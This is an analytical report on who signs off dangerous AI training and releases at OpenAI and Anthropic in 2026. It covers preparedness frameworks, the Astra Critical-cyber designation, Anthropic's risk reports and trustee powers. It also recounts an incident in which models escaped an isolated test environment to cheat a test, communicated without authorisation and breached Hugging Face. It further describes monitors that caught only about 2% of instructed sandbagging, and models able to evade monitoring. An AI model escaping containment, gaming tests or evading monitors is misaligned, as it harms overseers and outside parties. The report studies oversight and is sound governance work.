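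### What changed from the 2023 version

The framework's list of changes since December 2023 describes the governance process as clarified and mentions no change in who decides. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its work, and removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. It also gave less priority to safety drills, preferring to have testers continuously try to break its safeguards.

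For an approver, the most important change is in the evidence that safeguards work. OpenAI used to check them by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. This makes sense, because a model that refuses dangerous questions in a test may still answer them when an attacker rephrases them. But the approver now has to judge whether the safeguards together "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and careful people could disagree about that.

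### The legal framework and the Irish board

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It has its own three risk tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level.

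The document is clearer about which company is legally responsible than about who approves a model. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the EU and must comply with the Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". If the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not specify who approves it. The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions.

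Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days. The framework places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. The framework does not describe any power for the Irish directors to veto a release. As directors of the company that legally provides the models, they might be able to keep a model off the EU market, but a subsidiary's board would probably find it hard to defy the parent company.

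### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

Whoever approves a release relies on the people who test the model and write the reports. OpenAI reorganised these people in July 2026, when it moved its safety work back into its research organisation. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at about the same time. The company also lost Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

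The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, which the outlet later said it should have done. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

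Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, so they are partly disputing whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI did not name a successor in its statement to The Next Web. Heidecke and Scandinaro held two of the posts whose holders can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and both left those posts within about three months of its publication.

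None of this changed the formal sign-off chain, which runs through the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. It could still affect the quality of the advice. Experts who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and engineers can easily ignore a separate risk team. But experts inside a product team may find it harder to object to that team's launch. If they report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, that should give them some protection.

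### Astra becomes the first Critical model

OpenAI soon had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. On 7 August 2026, weeks after disclosing that other models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company announced that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The company tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and extended its monitoring. The announcement does not mention the fast track, although it seems to have been designed for situations much like this one.

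On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. It gave no release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes strong evidence for the Critical designation. In one test, Astra worked for 29 hours without expert guidance and broke into a widely used browser through previously unknown flaws. That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the testers asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's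 previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the Critical designation even though it could have used that result to argue for a lower one, and the choice delayed a major product.

The company attached several conditions to the release:

- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. Verified defenders would follow, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
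- A monitoring system would check Astra's reasoning and actions when it used tools, and could pause or end many tasks that looked unauthorised.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk would face stricter refusals.
- Users would have to put up with false alarms, which could interrupt legitimate work.

The first condition matters a great deal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. The people who decide which organisations join the programme are therefore making small release decisions, and a mistake could undo much of the protection.

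### The risks that OpenAI accepted

Some risk remained. The monitor runs alongside Astra rather than checking each action first, so the model can do damage before the monitor intervenes. For certain requests from outside software, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the task.

A more awkward problem is that the test results may be unreliable. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a programming test and hide the fact, the first layer of its monitoring system caught only about 2% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it deliberately failed any real test. But OpenAI's judgment that Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement rests partly on test scores. The approver has to rely on the applicant's assurances, as ministers relied on MI5's assurances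 about its computer system, but here the applicant could be misled too.

Outside testing was also incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute did not have time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. The approvers therefore released the model without those results.

They also had no published standard for a Critical model, since the Preparedness Framework describes safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Unless an unpublished standard existed, whoever approved Astra's safeguards was also deciding which safeguards a Critical model needed.

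### Who approved each step

OpenAI has published a lot about why it released Astra and much less about who decided.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decided, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability | "Us", with no person or committee named |
| 7 August | Pauses internal work that does not meet the new security requirements | "We" |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical | "We" |
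| 3 September | Releases Astra with safeguards it considers sufficient | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" made the decision |

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have determined that Astra was Critical. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did, and The Next Web noted in August that the company had not said who decided to slow the model down.

The system card in the last row says that an internal Safeguards Report informed both the group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the company followed its own procedure and that the group supported the release, though the passage does not state what the group recommended or whether any member disagreed. "Leadership" could mean the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had chosen. This falls short of the standard the American senators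 wanted for wiretap approvals, which was that they lead to "an identifiable person."

The board's role is also unclear. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not mention it. The directors may well have discussed Astra privately, and the framework did not require them to approve it.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, after a pause in some of its training, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and Axios both described the change as a rewrite.

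No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for training and said the company was still working on a framework for them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards from research through to public release. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, would begin examining OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. With that access, they might catch an error that the Safety Advisory Group had missed.

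The new framework could give the board or an outsider a say over Critical models. Under the current rules, the Safety Advisory Group would review that change and make a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate would decide whether to adopt it.

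## OpenAI: approving training runs after the July 2026 incident

A sign-off chain for releases cannot catch a dangerous model that the company never plans to release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got out of the isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this, largely because it was trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra, the model the company later designated Critical, was not involved.

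OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the models. In late May one team saw a model using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that the models had controlled an internal service. They took the service offline and began fixing the weaknesses they knew about. Testing restarted on 7 July, and by the next day the models were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect anything suspicious until 19 July.

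Two of these decisions were in effect approvals, because staff let a run continue in June and restarted the tests in July. The leaders handling the July response did not realise how much the models had been communicating, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that employees made safety decisions at every step, and argues that OpenAI had made commitments to attorneys general about this kind of decision.

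### The monitors were watching other work

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It had concentrated the software on frontier training runs and models in internal use, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". For these tests, OpenAI had also left out some of the protections in customers' versions, to measure what the models could do at full strength.

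OpenAI had ranked its work by risk but underestimated how dangerous these tests could be. Its summary of the incident does not attribute the missing monitors to a low estimate of this particular model. Any scheme that ties the approval level to risk is vulnerable to underestimating danger, because somebody has to estimate the risk first. If the estimate is too low, the work gets weaker safeguards and may never reach the senior person who would have questioned it. The FBI had this problem when staff labelled an American as a foreigner and so skipped the lawyer's approval.

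OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may be less effective against a new kind of misbehaviour.

### What stopped in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could resume. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones.

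Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and the possibility that Astra was Critical had given it another reason to slow down.

OpenAI then required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the incident. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. This is an improvement because nobody can now exempt a test by classing that type of work as low-risk, but someone still has to judge how capable an unfinished model is.

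The rule for serious alerts is better still. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff now need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June they let the test carry on because they saw no need to stop it. Responders also don't have to find a senior executive before pausing. That seems right, since a mistaken pause wastes OpenAI's time and money, while a mistaken decision to continue can harm another company.

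This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, so researchers will have a reason to ask for less monitoring.

### The September guidelines, step by step

In September another research model took advantage of a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September the company published guidelines for approving reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. A detailed account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the following steps for starting a run or continuing one:

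1. Staff prepare a safety case. It explains how training will discourage misbehaviour, how the environment will contain the model, and how monitors will watch it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
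5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case after approval, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect immediately.

The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and the response to any incident. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), their performance reviews should take both into account, so that training teams have a reason to push for safety themselves. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This covers a case the August rule may miss, in which the people on call never respond.

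Internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check whether it is true. 卜 explains that OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its models do in training, testing and internal use, to help investigators trace problems. After a serious incident, the company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

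Staff should also be able to trace everything a misbehaving model contributed to, such as data it generated or work it graded, so they can undo the effects. Stopping a run does not help much if its output has already gone into training the next model.

### Training resumes

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company had set its strongest models to attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included ways to escape hardened machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The environment had looked secure to its designers before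 the attack, so a safety case that relies on containment needs retesting as models improve.

The post's stated subject is how OpenAI secures its training environments, not who approved the restart. Restarting a paused frontier run is the kind of decision for which the September guidelines recommend a safety case and several vetoes.

By November, OpenAI had automated part of its response. Its 18 November post divides its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July the models were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI detected them, so noticing the problem and deciding to act had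 been a bigger obstacle than how quickly staff could halt the models.

### Which parts were rules

The technical controls were more developed than the approvals. OpenAI wrote in September that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier run continues, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It did not think safety cases could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜 often writes "must" where OpenAI wrote "should", which makes the guidelines sound more binding than they were.

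| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Required since August |
| Pausing after 30 minutes if staff cannot rule out a serious alert | Expected of staff since August |
| No internet access during frontier training | In force by October |
| Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | In force by November |
| Safety documentation before a run | Recommended in September |
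| Dissent report, reply and individual vetoes | Recommended in September, with OpenAI starting to put them in place |
| Safety in performance reviews, and access for the committee and auditors | Recommended in September, with OpenAI starting to put them in place |
| Automatic pause when nobody answers an alert | Recommended in September, with OpenAI starting to put it in place |

OpenAI expected to keep revising the guidelines.

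### Three vetoes inside one company

On paper, the individual vetoes are much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend. If OpenAI follows its guidelines, the head of safety alone can block a training run. But under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can release the finished model even if every safety specialist in the company objects. A strong early check makes sense because training creates the danger, but it is odd that the check at release is weaker.

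All three veto-holders named in the guidelines work for OpenAI, which wants the run to go ahead. One of them may also be in charge of the run, since research heads and vice presidents lead training as well as review the safety case. The British surveillance code discourages this overlap. The conflict is less serious than with a single approver, because the other two can still say no, but in practice the run may face only two vetoes.

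Even those two may not be fully independent. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If the head of safety reports to a vice president who wants a run to start, vetoing it means defying their boss. The head of safety would be freer to object if someone outside the research organisation, such as the board's committee, had to approve any decision to dismiss them or cut their pay.

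Neither 卜 nor 凤凰网 mentions whether OpenAI's chief executive can overrule a veto. If the chief executive can, the vetoes are only strong recommendations, unlike a British judge's refusal of a warrant, which a minister cannot overrule.

The dissent report is probably the best idea in the guidelines. Senior officials and judges approved the Carter Page applications partly because nobody had the job of finding what the case agents had left out. The dissenter has that job, and because the training team must reply, reviewers can see disagreements that might otherwise never have reached them. But the dissenter needs to see the original records, not just the safety case. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether the dissenter comes from a different team or from the training team itself, in which case they might be reluctant to criticise a close colleague's work.

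Performance reviews could work against the rest of the scheme. A leader who loses a bonus over an incident has a reason to prevent incidents, but also to avoid the tests that reveal them or to class them as minor. OpenAI could reduce this problem by rewarding leaders for reporting trouble early, even when the report delays their own run.

Outside scrutiny of the July decisions was limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a study of how the models had behaved, conducted by two staff members of METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI is reviewing its own processes for responding to such incidents. A post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), criticised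 the company's technical report for lacking self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. By comparison, IPCO's inspectors read the approvers' files as well as the applicants'.

### Would the guidelines have prevented the July incident?

The approval steps might have helped, though probably not when staff made the most obvious mistake. The steps apply to training runs, but the models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Restarting a test on 7 July would not clearly have needed a safety case or gone to the three leaders. In August, OpenAI separately promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and those rules are more directly relevant to what went wrong.

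The guidelines could have made a difference earlier. OpenAI later found that complex forms of cheating had become more common while the research model was in training. Unauthorised communication had not increased much overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, had increased sharply. A dissenter who examined the records in June, and knew what the other team had seen in May, would have had good grounds to argue against continuing. This assumes OpenAI would have counted an internal research model as frontier. It should have, but its August pause in reinforcement learning covered only models intended for release, so the guidelines need to include internal models explicitly.

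Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can serve this purpose. He is criticising a different proposal, in which outside auditors can halt development if a company fails to show that a model is safe to deploy. His objection that such checks come too late is weaker against OpenAI's guidelines, because they apply during training. But he also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to continue, and dangerous work could go ahead with "a stamp of approval".

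This is a serious problem for OpenAI, whose reviewers are insiders and face that pressure more directly than an auditor would. A written argument can still expose a specific false assumption, such as the belief that a test environment has no route to the internet, even if it cannot prove that the model is safe. But leaders may treat a document that survived one colleague's criticism as proof of safety. Westover would rather restrict AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using any model less than six months old for it. That rule would be easier to check than a safety case, though it would also restrict models that posed little danger.

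### Rivals can ignore the guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines do not bind any other company. A rival can start a similar run without a dissent report or a veto, which gives OpenAI's leaders a reason to hurry. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to help companies develop common practices and is not seeking to impose requirements.

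In an OpenAI post after the incident, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). They argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which is sensible after July, but the proposal does not specify the limit or what a company would have to do to pass.

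## Anthropic: from two named approvers to risk reports and trustee powers

Anthropic's chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve its most dangerous models. Their powers come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, changing what the two approvers must decide much more than who they are.

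### Version 2: proving that a model is below the threshold

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), stronger models needed stronger safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use a biological weapon needed protections called ASL-3, against both misuse and theft of the weights. The sign-off chain worked as follows:

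1. Staff ran a full set of tests when a model was much more capable than the last one they had fully tested, or after six months of improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full tests at their own discretion.
2. Staff wrote a Capability Report, which argued that the model was far enough below each capability threshold and recommended whether to deploy it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the report had made its case, and settled any questions about deployment.
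4. If they chose to deploy, they sent their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.
5. If the report had not made its case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Staff then wrote a Safeguards Report, and the same two people decided whether the protections were good enough.

The fifth step put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, which is right when tests are inconclusive, as they often are.

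Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, about the policy. Under version 2, Anthropic told the board and the trust about a deployment but did not have to ask either for permission. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

Requiring two approvers improves on OpenAI's rule, which requires only one. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions, which seems to amount to a veto. But the policy had no rule for what happened if the officer and the head of the company disagreed, and it gave the officer no fixed term or protection against dismissal.

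Criticism could also arrive too late to affect a decision, because Anthropic generally collected feedback on these reports to improve its methods for next time. The two approvers would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding only on "high-stakes issues."

### Version 3: one report for many models

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.3, in May, revised a threshold for weapons and the rules for updates about individual models, but kept the same approvers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

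Its main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. At a minimum, that includes any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

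| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the main report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two |
| Who approves training and deployment | The same two | The same two |
| If it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold | Anthropic acts as though it has | Anthropic gives its own view in the Risk Report |
| When the board and the trust find out | Before deployment goes ahead | Promptly after the two have approved the report |
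| When the board and the trust must approve | Only the board, for changes to the policy | The board for changes to the policy; both for a report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors |
| Who chooses outside reviewers | No rule | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |

The approvers now receive the colleagues' criticism before they decide, which is a clear gain. But the board and the trust have lost Anthropic's promise to tell them before it goes ahead.

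The Risk Report is also only loosely connected to any release. It covers models that were already in use on a set date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a much stronger model between reports, it must publish a separate risk analysis for that model, but the approval steps for Risk Reports do not clearly apply to this analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has a general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. There is no separate procedure for training runs, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines would let any of three leaders veto one.

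When Anthropic starts using a dangerous model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This resembles IPCO's after-the-event inspections, except that Anthropic is inspecting itself.

### When two approvers are not enough

Who must approve depends on whether Anthropic relies on what its policy calls marginal risk analysis, not on how dangerous the model is. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

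This argument is worth singling out because any company can make it about any model, and it gets easier to make as the industry becomes more reckless. People with less to gain from a launch should check it.

But the rule leaves out cases that are at least as serious. If Anthropic built a far more dangerous model and argued that its safeguards were adequate, the usual two approvers would be enough. The drafters also influence who has to approve the report, because they choose which arguments to include and how much weight to give each one. FBI staff had a similar influence when they labelled their own searches.

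### What the trust can and cannot do

Version 3.2 expanded the trust's role in April 2026. The trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange it. The reviewers need the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

The power over reviewers is probably the most useful of these, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Under the policy, a reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers and their managers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They may criticise the company publicly as long as they do not disclose its confidential information.

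None of this lets the trust block an ordinary release. Outside reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company does not have to wait for those comments or follow the reviewers' recommendations. Anthropic hopes outside reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

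The trust comes closest to a veto when marginal risk analysis plays a major role, because Anthropic then needs its approval. But some of the models in the report may already have been on sale for months, and the policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw them if the trust refused.

The trust also has less power over the company as a whole than its name suggests. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing shows that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would run the company once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

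### The lapses of 2024

Approvers can only be as good as the tests behind their reports. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its log of updates:

- Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to.
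- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required between a model and the next threshold.

The late tests probably mattered least, though they attracted attention because they were a clear breach. Anthropic said the extra days had allowed better testing. The missing techniques matter more, because a model tested under poor conditions looks less dangerous than it is, and the approvers may then clear it by mistake. Anthropic's internal Capability Report disclosed this limitation, so the two approvers could at least have taken it into account.

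Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded partly by loosening the rules, for instance by extending the interval between tests to six months. That may have been sensible, since rushing can make tests worse, but Anthropic had an interest in relaxing its own deadline. An outside firm is now supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Like the Australian Ombudsman's inspectors, the firm does not judge whether the decisions were right.

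### Staff who think the policy has been broken

Under version 2, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously, but the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also one of the two approvers. Staff could take complaints about the officer to the board through a separate route.

Under the current policy, employees can take a complaint to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate, so it can notice if managers keep dismissing the same concern. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. A procedure published in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be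 a violation, which should help those who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

Employees can report a problem only if they know about it. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information, it has promised to share them with at least 200 people and to give other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. That is still many more people than usually see a surveillance warrant, and some of them will know the systems better than the approvers do.

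### An eleven-month gap in the safeguards

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026. Its findings were less reassuring than the first report's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written from a security specialist's point of view, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

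Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. These filters screen conversations for dangerous content, and Anthropic relies on them to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The company revised its earlier assessment of that risk upward.

This is the most worrying evidence about what reaches Anthropic's approvers. Anyone who approved a model during those months probably relied on a partly wrong description of the filters, much as British ministers relied on MI5's description of its computer system. Version 2 had required the two approvers to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, so an eleven-month gap could fall between two reviews. Continuous testing of the filters would have protected better than another sign-off.

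However, the public knows about the gap because Anthropic published it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He adds that his view holds only if Anthropic is not leaving out the worst of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Claude cannot count as an independent reviewer of whether models like Claude can be trusted, and Anthropic warns in its own policy that advanced models might manipulate the evidence used to assess them. Even so, Claude may well spot errors that tired staff miss.

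METR also reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions, but the review is less trustworthy because Anthropic could have suppressed it. The policy's formal process for outside reviews does not allow such a veto, and METR expects different terms in future.

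### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Version 3 has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

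In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

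METR read the private version along with a large amount of other confidential data. From one of Anthropic's leading indicators, it calculated an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

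The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer should have seen the private version, doubts included, so the public wording probably misled outsiders more than them. The rule they were applying had also changed. Under version 2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached a threshold, and a report that called crossing it "plausible" would probably have failed that test. Under version 3, the company treats this threshold as reached only if it determines that the model has reached it, so the same evidence can lead to the opposite result.

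Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises a second METR study, which covered the situation in October. The study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. More than half of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

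In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

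Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time a company can observe runaway progress it may be too late to prepare for it. It is less reassuring that Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in three months, and took the last step five days after METR, an outside evaluator, published its findings. The timing suggests that the approvers in August relied on an estimate that could easily have fallen on either side of the threshold, though it does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

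The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, but crossing it does not bring in a more senior approver. Because Anthropic based its announcement on future models, it could argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should settle how the company interprets the rule.

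### Was the rewrite an improvement?

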